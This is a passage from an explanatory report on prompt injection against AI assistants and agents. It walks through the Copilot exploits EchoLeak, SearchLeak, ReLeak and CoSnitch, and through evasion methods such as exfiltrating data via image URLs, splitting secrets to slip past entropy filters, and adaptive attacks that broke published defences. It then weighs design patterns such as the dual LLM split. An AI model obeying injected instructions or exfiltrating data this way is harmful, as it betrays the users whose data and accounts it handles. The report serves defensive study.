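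The attempt rates in the middle column make the filters' success hard to interpret. A filter that inspects finished requests should not affect how often the agent tries to send one, but attempts fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the entropy filter was active, but their description of the filter doesn't explain how the model could have known about it.

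The abstract says that splitting bypasses simple DLP mechanisms, although the team did not run the split attacks against either filter. For the entropy filter, arithmetic supports the claim. The filter calculates how varied the characters in a value are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the value's characters that are i. For a value of n characters, H is largest when every character is different, and it then equals log₂ n. The pieces in the worked example had four characters, so their entropy was at most log₂ 4 = 2, below the filter's threshold of 4.0. No piece of that length could trigger the filter, even if the full secret would.

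To detect a secret sent in pieces, a DLP system could store what an agent has already sent and check the combined text. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing requests across a session and limiting their number. This would catch a secret that the agent sends in order within a few minutes, but would be less effective if the attacker also rewrote each piece or waited until the system had discarded its record. In the same experiment, a list of approved domains stopped every request. Such a list checks the destination rather than the content, so splitting the data would not get around it, though attackers have other ways to do so.

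Lan and colleagues tested no commercial DLP product, and they made the attack easy. The private data was already in the prompt, the developer's instructions contained little more than the format for tool calls, and the model was small. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow complicated instructions more reliably. That is plausible for split attacks, where the small model's failure to follow the instructions protected the data. But stronger models also recognise and refuse more attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found much lower success rates in their competition, which suggests that the 88% would not apply to a current commercial agent.

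### Routes that the company's checks do not cover

An assistant that runs in a vendor's cloud can read a file, compose a request and send it without going through the company's mail server or web gateway. It also acts with the user's permissions, so the service treats its actions as the user's own.

Suppose Maria gives her assistant access to her cloud files, and a hostile email makes the assistant share a contract with an outside address. The tool call contains only a file name and an email address. The attacker downloads the contract from the cloud service as an invited guest. The contract's text never appears in an outgoing message, so only a rule inside the cloud service could stop the transfer.

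EchoLeak was the first well-known case among several leaks that researchers have demonstrated from Microsoft's Copilot products since 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim found the flaw in January 2025, reported it to Microsoft and published the details in June, after Microsoft had addressed it. The attack began with an email and required no click from the victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that it could reach any data in Copilot's context. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and the data left in the address of an image that the victim's browser loaded automatically. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns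 that it may work on other assistants that retrieve documents to answer questions.

*A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, from The Next Web, describes SearchLeak, a June 2026 attack in which Varonis, a data security company, combined three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. The first let a link to a genuine microsoft.com address deliver the injected instructions with a single click from the victim. The second was a timing flaw in the code that cleans HTML, and the third let an outsider make Bing's servers send requests. The data left through Bing and, according to Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, could include emails, meeting details and one-time login codes.

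Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, but assessments of its severity differed. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Varonis called it critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no action by the user.

Varonis disclosed another chain of flaws, CoSnitch, in August. The attack also began with a malicious link, and it planted false content in the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack got around Copilot's guardrails and could expose sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers.

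*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed the most recent case on 3 December, a set of three separate attacks on Copilot by researchers at Cato AI Labs. Each begins with an email that can remain unread. When the user later asks Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material and follows the email's instructions. Copilot can have access to the user's work emails, chats and files, depending on the permissions.

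According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), one of the three attacks sends data out through the address of an image, another through a link in a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot runs. In the image attack, the victim's browser sends the data to the attacker by way of Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). A company that trusts Microsoft's domains would probably allow that request. The code attack succeeded even though Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, blocked outgoing traffic.

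On 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, Microsoft fixed the flaws behind the three attacks, all of which had got past its defences against prompt injection. Cato knows of no case where they were used against real targets. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that "too little progress has been made" in the year since the same team exposed EchoLeak.

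### What the Copilot attacks imply about DLP

These reports are evidence that Copilot's built-in protections failed, but they do not describe tests against an active DLP policy. How such a policy would likely perform has to be inferred from what Microsoft's controls check.

The three main DLP controls for Copilot would probably not have stopped ReLeak, even in a company that had turned them all on. Neither the user's ordinary request nor the attacker's unlabelled email would have triggered them, so Copilot could still have read the attacker's instructions. Careful labelling could have reduced the damage, though. If the control for labelled items worked as Microsoft describes, Copilot would not have used their content, and the attacker could have reached only unlabelled data.

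Microsoft's optional control on emails from outside the organisation might have kept the attacker's email out of Copilot's answers. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the instructions arrived through a link.

Rules elsewhere in the company would have had little to inspect. A mail server checks outgoing email, but none of the three ReLeak attacks sent the data by email. A web gateway that decrypted the traffic could have inspected the browser's request to Bing, but detecting the leak would have required a rule that matched the data in whatever form the attacker had chosen. A request from Microsoft's servers, as in SearchLeak, would not have passed through the gateway.

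DLP for Copilot can also fail without an attacker. In early 2026, a software fault reportedly let Copilot summarise emails with a confidential label, even though a DLP policy should have excluded them. Such a fault affects the one control that would have limited the damage from ReLeak. An administrator can check for these faults by applying the label to a harmless test email and regularly asking Copilot to summarise it.

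### Actions that leak nothing

All of these failures concern confidentiality. DLP helps even less when an attacker wants the agent to do something other than reveal data, which is the aim of most attacks in Wang and colleagues' survey.

Suppose Maria lets her assistant pay invoices, and an attacker's email makes it pay a false one. The payment order contains an amount, a name and an account number, just as a genuine one does, so a rule that blocked it because of its content would block genuine payments too. Maria loses money, but no private data has reached anyone who should not have it.

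A deletion gives the software even less to check. If a hostile email makes the assistant delete a signed contract, the tool call may contain only a command and a file number. A call to cancel a booking or accept a meeting may contain just as little. An organisation could write a rule against each of these actions, but its users also ask for them every day.

If Maria had asked her assistant to delete the contract because the deal fell through, it would have produced exactly the same tool call as the hijacked one. Lan and colleagues make this point about web requests, where it is hard to establish whether a request reflects the user's intent or the injected instructions. Inspecting the call's content cannot settle this, because the difference lies in the text that led the model to make the call.

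## Why keyword filters and classifiers miss injected instructions

If a tool call doesn't reveal an attack, a defender can check the text that led to it. Four common measures work on incoming text: keyword lists, trained classifiers, markers around untrusted text, and training the model to ignore instructions in data. All four have trouble with sentences like the one about the signed form from Maria's business partner, which is an instruction to the assistant only if Maria has made it one.

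### Keyword lists

A keyword filter uses ordinary code to search each email or web page for phrases from known attacks, such as wording that tells a model to disregard its earlier instructions. It blocks or removes whatever matches. This takes little compute and stops people who copy attacks they found online.

An attacker can avoid the list by using other words or another language. The list may also block a security newsletter about prompt injection because it matches several phrases. The partner's sentence contains nothing suspicious, and neither does an attacker's email that politely asks for a different document to be sent to a different address. Adding "please send" to the list would block much of Maria's mail.

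### Trained classifiers

An injection classifier learns from examples of harmless text and known attacks. It scores each new text, and the system blocks any that scores above a set threshold. Because the classifier doesn't need an exact phrase, it can catch many rewordings that a keyword list would miss.

But a classifier that sees only the email has to give the partner's sentence the same score whatever Maria asked for. Flagging such sentences would block ordinary requests between colleagues, while allowing them would also let through attacks written in the same tone.

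*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in tests of a classifier from Protect AI. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks, the classifier stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also reduced task completion without any attack from 85% to 40%. The second test used direct injections that asked for a language task other than the intended one. Depending on the type of attack, 82–97% succeeded with the classifier and 83–97% without it.

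A detector that scores well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, which had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another benchmark. A very simple adaptive attack made it miss all of them. EchoLeak also got past a classifier.

### Marking untrusted text

In spotlighting, the agent's code marks which parts of the prompt are trusted and which are not, and the developer instructs the model how to treat each part. This method doesn't try to detect attacks. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to forget the request.

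Markers show the model where text came from, information that a classifier usually lacks, but they don't settle what the model should do with that text. If Maria asks her assistant to deal with whatever her partner needs, the assistant has to act on marked text, so the developer can't forbid that outright. The model must judge which marked instructions serve Maria's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to serve it.

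In the AgentDojo tests by Ying and colleagues, spotlighting reduced the success rate of the most effective attack from 45% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the task completion rate when there was no attack from 85% to 62.5%. The small agent that Lan and colleagues tested got no benefit from markers around web content.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions, by adding them to the data portion of training examples and rewarding answers that ignore them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two published versions of this method. The model learns its own rule for recognising which instructions to ignore, and nobody can read or check that rule.

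A model that learned to ignore every instruction in an email would be safe from the attacker, but it would also ignore her partner's instructions when Maria wanted it to follow them. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent, and another example is an agent that has to follow a project's configuration file. They found that existing benchmarks mostly leave these tasks out, which makes any defence that works by disregarding what the agent reads look more effective than it is.

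### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks against twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their automated attacks all generate candidate texts, measure how close each one comes to the attacker's goal, and use the best ones to produce the next batch. One version trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better candidates. Another has a language model modify the best candidates, as in selective breeding. A third uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's output, but they found these attacks unreliable. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

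Two of the twelve defences mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user himself tries to get forbidden content from the model. These are the results for the ten that address prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
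| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a second model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

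With the benchmark's own fixed attacks, the team had measured rates as low as 1% for the first two defences. MetaSecAlign's published rate was 2%.

Many of the attacks that got past the classifiers looked like routine office notes and did not openly contradict the user. According to Nasr and colleagues, a classifier could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms. Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated the style of system-level instructions, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role largely from how it sounds.

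On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Unlike most real attackers, these had plenty of computing power, and their search program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. The team tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure how much effort it took. The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. Still, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, where they bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

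### Why fixed tests made the defences look strong

For most of the twelve defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested each defence on collections of known attacks that predated it. Some had also used similar attacks to train or tune the defence, so a good score may only have meant that it recognised familiar examples. When developers did use automated attacks, they usually ran a general-purpose program on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence.

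Many old attacks also no longer work, even on an undefended agent. Ying and colleagues ran seven types of attack on AgentDojo, and six of them succeeded less than 4% of the time without any defence. The seventh succeeded 45% of the time, so it was the only serious test. A written warning to the model, one of the defences they compared, kept the first six below 3% but left the seventh at 47%. A developer who had tested the warning only on the first six could have reported a very low attack success rate for a defence that did almost nothing.

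In Wang and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated optimisation, but tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. *AgentVisor*, from April 2026, also leaves out optimised attacks, on the grounds that they are expensive and often fail to transfer between settings.

### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of these measures can argue that even a breakable filter is useful, because it stops copied attacks, which are many of the attacks an ordinary inbox receives, and forces a serious attacker to spend time and risk detection. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling classifiers a useful but limited component of a broader defence. They are more critical of defences that only change the prompt, where the same kinds of attack worked with and without the defence.

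There is good evidence that added layers of defence reduce the success rate of attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the company's report on its tests of the model) describes classifiers called probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In coding tests, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios without probes and in four with them.

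In some products, Anthropic also offers "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The card describes the two layers as failing independently because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But text that makes a harmful action look routine might mislead both, so a buyer can't assume the combined miss rate is the product of the two without testing them together.

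### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker can often send more than one email. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

These numbers come from a benchmark of tool use by the security company Gray Swan, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding. The benchmark's attacks had already worked on several models. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives much lower rates for coding. When the model used extended thinking, reasoning at length before acting, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time after one attempt and 10.0% after 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

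The tool-use figures can be compared with a simple calculation. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.047, this gives:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

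The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The easy ones fall early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts. After ten attempts the attacker had failed in 66.4% of cases, and in more than half of those the next 90 attempts also failed. The formula therefore overstates the risk from a persistent attacker, though by far less than the single-attempt figure understates it.

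### Newer models

Success rates have since fallen considerably. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 replaces the old tool-use benchmark, which its models had nearly mastered, with one based on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The results with extended thinking are:

| Test | Share of single attempts that succeeded | Success with repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New benchmark, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
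| New benchmark, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Coding, Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Browser use, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |
| Browser use, Opus 5 with auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |

The result of the same coding test can be reported as 0.56% of attempts or a third of scenarios, depending on the measure. Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving, so the higher figure for Opus 5 (33%, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5) doesn't show that Opus 5 is weaker at coding.

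Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the exact setting and risks detection with every attempt. However, the coding test was easier on the model in one respect, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also reports that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

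### What a buyer or auditor can conclude

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. That limit applies only to attacks and scenarios like those tested.

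In earlier computer-use tests, where the model operates a graphical interface, Shade had no success in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate in a graphical interface of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from better attacks, but a buyer who had expected the next version to match Opus 4.5's result would have been badly wrong.

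A supplier's percentage score for resisting prompt injection means little without the number of attempts, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, the safeguards that were active and what the attacker knew about them. Suppliers don't always publish these details. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for models current in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks, and Google reported no injection tests.

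The number of targets also matters. Suppose 1,000 employees at a company use an assistant that follows injected instructions in 0.2% of attempts, and an attacker emails each of them once. On average, two assistants will follow the attacker's instructions. Depending on the attacker's skill, the success rate may be lower or higher than that of the attacks selected for a benchmark.

Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence that keeps weakening under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". An auditor should therefore assume that some injected instruction will eventually get through, and check what the agent would then have permission to do.

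## Choosing what to separate: design patterns and the split between planner and reader

To find out what a hijacked agent could do, a defender lists the untrusted content it reads, the private data it can reach, and everything it can change or send. For Maria's assistant, the list might look like this:

| Question | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What untrusted content does it read? | Emails and web pages | Attachments, images and calendar invitations |
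| What private data can it reach? | The account number | The rest of the inbox, including password reset messages |
| What can it change or send? | Outgoing mail | Web requests, and links or images in its answers |

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes calendar invitations on the list because anyone can send one. Links and images belong there too because data can leave through their URLs, as it did in EchoLeak. Two rules of thumb help defenders spot dangerous combinations in such a list.

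### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into stealing data. Maria's assistant has all three, and her inbox alone contains both private data and untrusted content.

Users can create this combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers, and no supplier controls which tools are combined. Sometimes a single tool provides the whole combination. GitHub's official server for the protocol could read public bug reports and private code, and publish changes, so a stranger's bug report could lead an agent to publish private data.

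The remedy is to remove one of the three. Willison (2026) considers outside communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. He gives the example of Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT option that limits outgoing network requests. Lockdown Mode does not stop an injected instruction from making an answer wrong.

Anthropic's recent results raise the question of whether developers still need to give anything up. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attacks failed against three Claude models running in auto mode. An Anthropic employee suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the announcement. The attacks covered 72 scenarios, so the result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent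 from running a malicious software package that a project's setup instructions describe as routine. He still plans to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
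- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

The two rules differ on attacks that leak nothing, such as a false invoice that makes Maria's assistant pay a stranger. The lethal trifecta does not cover this attack. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant would need supervision because it processes untrusted input (the invoice), has access to a sensitive system (the bank account) and can change something (by making a payment).

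Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Maria's. Each way of complying removes something she might want:

- Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it cannot help with new clients.
- Without B, it has no access to sensitive data. It could research a client's website, but not manage her inbox.
- Without unrestricted C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Maria's assistant would also need limits on web requests. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that the agent has constructed.

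Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the wider scope but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This resolves the objection, but the rule now depends on developers correctly judging which systems are sensitive.

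An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Text from the web would still be in its context and could distort its answer, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere.

The rule can also miss risks in a team of agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team that pays a company's suppliers. One agent reads the suppliers' emails, another checks invoices, and two more approve and make payments. No single agent has much authority, but an instruction in an email can pass from agent to agent until it reaches one that can act on it. An inventory should therefore treat agents that exchange text as one system.

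Alhindi ran each agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematically proved security properties. A fixed list determines which agents and tools each compartment can contact, so a developer can check the whole team's permissions before it runs. On AgentDojo, these restrictions reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The kernel cannot detect whether a permitted call is right, so an agent that approves invoices could still approve a false one.

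### Six design patterns

Removing a capability from the whole agent rules out every task that needs it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' six patterns instead restrict what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Their principle is that such text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The team, which included researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, thinks general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current models, so each pattern gives up some tasks.

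In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. Maria's assistant could open her unread mail on the screen but could not summarise it.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If Maria asks for a summary of her inbox, the plan is to read the inbox and display the summary, and the attacker's email cannot add a call to send mail. But if she asks the assistant to email today's appointments to her partner, the plan includes sending an email. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, because the plan already fixes it, but it can change the email's contents.

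The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of distributed computing. Suppose Maria wants this month's invoices forwarded to her accountant. The system gives each email to a separate model, which has no harmful tools and can only answer "yes" or "no" to whether the email contains an invoice. The system then forwards the emails marked "yes". An attacker can get a hostile email forwarded, which they could also have done by attaching an invoice, but that email cannot affect how the system handles the others.

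The dual LLM pattern generalises this arrangement. A planner selects the tool calls and never receives untrusted content, while a reader processes that content and has no tools.

In code-then-execute, the planner writes a short program that can call tools and readers. For Maria's summary, it might be:

```
mail = inbox.read(today)
summary = reader("Summarise these emails", mail)
show(summary)
```

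The program is complete before any email arrives, so an email can change the value of `summary` but not the sequence of steps. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern and also tracks where each value came from.

Context minimisation instead addresses hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose Maria pastes a paragraph from a website into a question about her mail. The model turns her question into a search, and the system deletes the question before the model writes an answer from the results. Instructions in the pasted paragraph can still distort the search, but they no longer directly influence the answer.

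The table shows how each pattern would affect Maria's assistant:

| Pattern | What it blocks | What it still lets through | Tasks it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | Any influence of emails on the model | Hostile text that Maria pastes into her request | Summaries, and replies based on an email |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside the plan | False or stolen content in planned calls | Tasks in which an email determines the next step |
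| Map-reduce | Influence of one email on the handling of others | A wrong answer about the hostile email itself | Tasks that require comparing the text of several emails |
| Dual LLM | Untrusted text reaching the planner | Corrupted summaries and drafts | Tasks in which the planner must understand an email |
| Code-then-execute | Changes to the program's steps | Corrupted values inside the program | Tasks whose steps the planner cannot write in advance |
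| Context minimisation | Direct influence of pasted text on the final answer | Instructions in the emails themselves | Answers that depend on details of the deleted request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice and order of its actions rarely depend on the content of the emails. But one of their examples shows why fixing the order of actions is not enough. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can plan to read the email, search the inbox, draft a reply and send it, but the email still determines what the assistant searches for. An attacker who sends the email can ask for confidential information and receive it in the planned reply.

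The team recommends combining patterns, since no single pattern is likely to suffice for every use. The paper supports its recommendations with ten case studies rather than attack tests.

### How the dual LLM pattern works

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models and a controller. The controller is ordinary code that runs the tools, stores text and passes messages between the models. When Maria asks for a summary of her latest email, the parts work together like this:

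1. The controller passes Maria's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it, but does not show it to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the reader.
5. The controller replaces the name $VAR1 with the text of the email and sends the prompt to the reader.
6. The reader writes a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
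7. The planner asks the controller to display "Your latest email, summarised: $VAR2".
8. The controller inserts the summary and shows the message to Maria.

If the email contains an instruction to send Maria's account number to a stranger, it reaches a model at step 5. That model may follow the instruction, but it has no tool for sending mail. The planner can send mail, but it sees only the names of the two variables that hold the email and the summary.

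The protection depends on the controller never passing the reader's free text to the planner. Passing the text through more models first doesn't make it safe, because each could reproduce an injected instruction. Willison allows an exception for answers the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system that uses this exception to sort bug reports. For each report, a reader with access to nothing else answers one question, and ordinary code converts its answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile report can change which word the main agent receives, but it cannot add any text. A single word can still do harm if the agent acts on it automatically. If Maria's assistant paid every emailed invoice that the reader classified as genuine, an attacker could get paid by making the reader answer "yes" to a fake one.

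The exception becomes less safe as the permitted answers get longer. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting the reader convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, is less sure, because a 30-character function name may be long enough to suggest a destructive command.

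Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

The split between planner and reader also prevents some tasks altogether. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the planner's inability to read the content of variables. If Maria asks her assistant to deal with whatever her business partner needs, the planner can have his email summarised and displayed. But it cannot read his request to send a form to the accountant, so it cannot decide to send the form.

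### What a corrupted reader can still do

The split protects the planner's choice of tool calls but does not ensure that the reader's output is accurate. An attacker's email could make the reader leave an urgent deadline out of a summary or invent a message from Maria's bank. If one reader summarises all five of her new emails together, the hostile email can distort the summary of the other four.

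The summary could also contain text meant to manipulate Maria. Willison's example is a message that persuades the user to copy disguised private data and paste it into an outside website. He also warns that the controller must not display links or images with arbitrary addresses.

Private data can also leave through a tool call that the planner intended to make. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models an assistant that drafts a reply to an email and has access to private notes. The injection causes the reader to quote the notes in the draft, which the assistant then sends as planned, without any added tool call.

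The same could happen to Maria if she asked her assistant to answer a new client using information from her files. The planner would get a draft from the reader, store it as a variable and send it to the client, as she requested. If the client was an attacker and the files given to the reader included her account number, the draft could contain that number.

The private data in a reader's prompt therefore matters as much as the reader's lack of tools. A reader that receives only the attacker's email cannot reveal any of Maria's data. An auditor judging a dual LLM system should check what each reader receives, where its output goes and which tools it has.

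### A test on OpenClaw

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured how much a split can help in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents. They used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

From the challenge's 461,640 submissions, Cheng and Tsao kept those that succeeded in its first phase and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent that used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and had no added defences. The agent resisted 97.2% of them, and the remaining 649 became the test set.

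Their defence has two parts. The first, isolation, divides the work between two agents. One reads the emails and can only store a summary. The other, the actor, can send mail but sees only the summary. The second part replaces free text with a structured message that has separate fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. The team tested each part alone and both together:

| Configuration | Successful attacks, of 649 | Attack success rate | Rate for the 173 attacks that stole data |
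| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 649 | 100% | 100% |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% | 28.3% |
| Two agents with free text | 2 | 0.31% | 0% |
| Two agents with structured messages | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Isolation made a larger difference than the structured summary. A single agent that writes a structured summary has read the hostile email and can still send mail. When the work is split between two agents, the one that reads the email has no tool for sending anything, so it can't send mail even if it tries to follow the email's instructions.

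The single agent's attack success rate is 100% because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded against it. Some may have succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, so the table probably overstates the benefit of every defence somewhat. The difference between two successful attacks and none is also too small to show that structured messages improve on isolation alone.

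Cheng and Tsao describe the defence as structural and independent of the model's behaviour, which is true of the agent that reads the emails but not of the actor. Unlike the planner in Willison's pattern, the actor reads text that another model has written under the attacker's influence. With the full defence, 63.7% of the injections left traces in the summaries. A code check looked for such traces but only recorded them, so the actor still received these summaries. It did not follow the injections in this test, but the design does not guarantee that it never would. The two successful attacks in the version with free text show that an instruction can pass through a summary.

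### Why zero successes do not bound a new attacker

With zero successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection. The attackers wrote them for the challenge's email assistant, not the divided agent, so most had no reason to make sure their instructions would remain in a summary.

An attacker who knows about the split needs text that the first agent will copy into its summary and that the actor will then accept as a reasonable thing to do. The 649 attacks are weak evidence of how hard this is, just as known attacks were weak evidence about the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. They also did not measure task completion, so the results don't show how well the divided agent does its ordinary work.

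A defender can justify a strict dual LLM system by its design, which is a better argument than a test score. If the controller passes only variable names to the planner, no wording of an email can change which tool calls the planner chooses. This holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet, but an attacker could still corrupt the content used in those calls.

### Giving the planner a short hint

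In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) try to support the tasks that a strict split rules out. One such task is fixing bugs with a programming agent. Anyone can submit a bug report, so the report is untrusted, but a planner that knows nothing about it cannot know what to fix.

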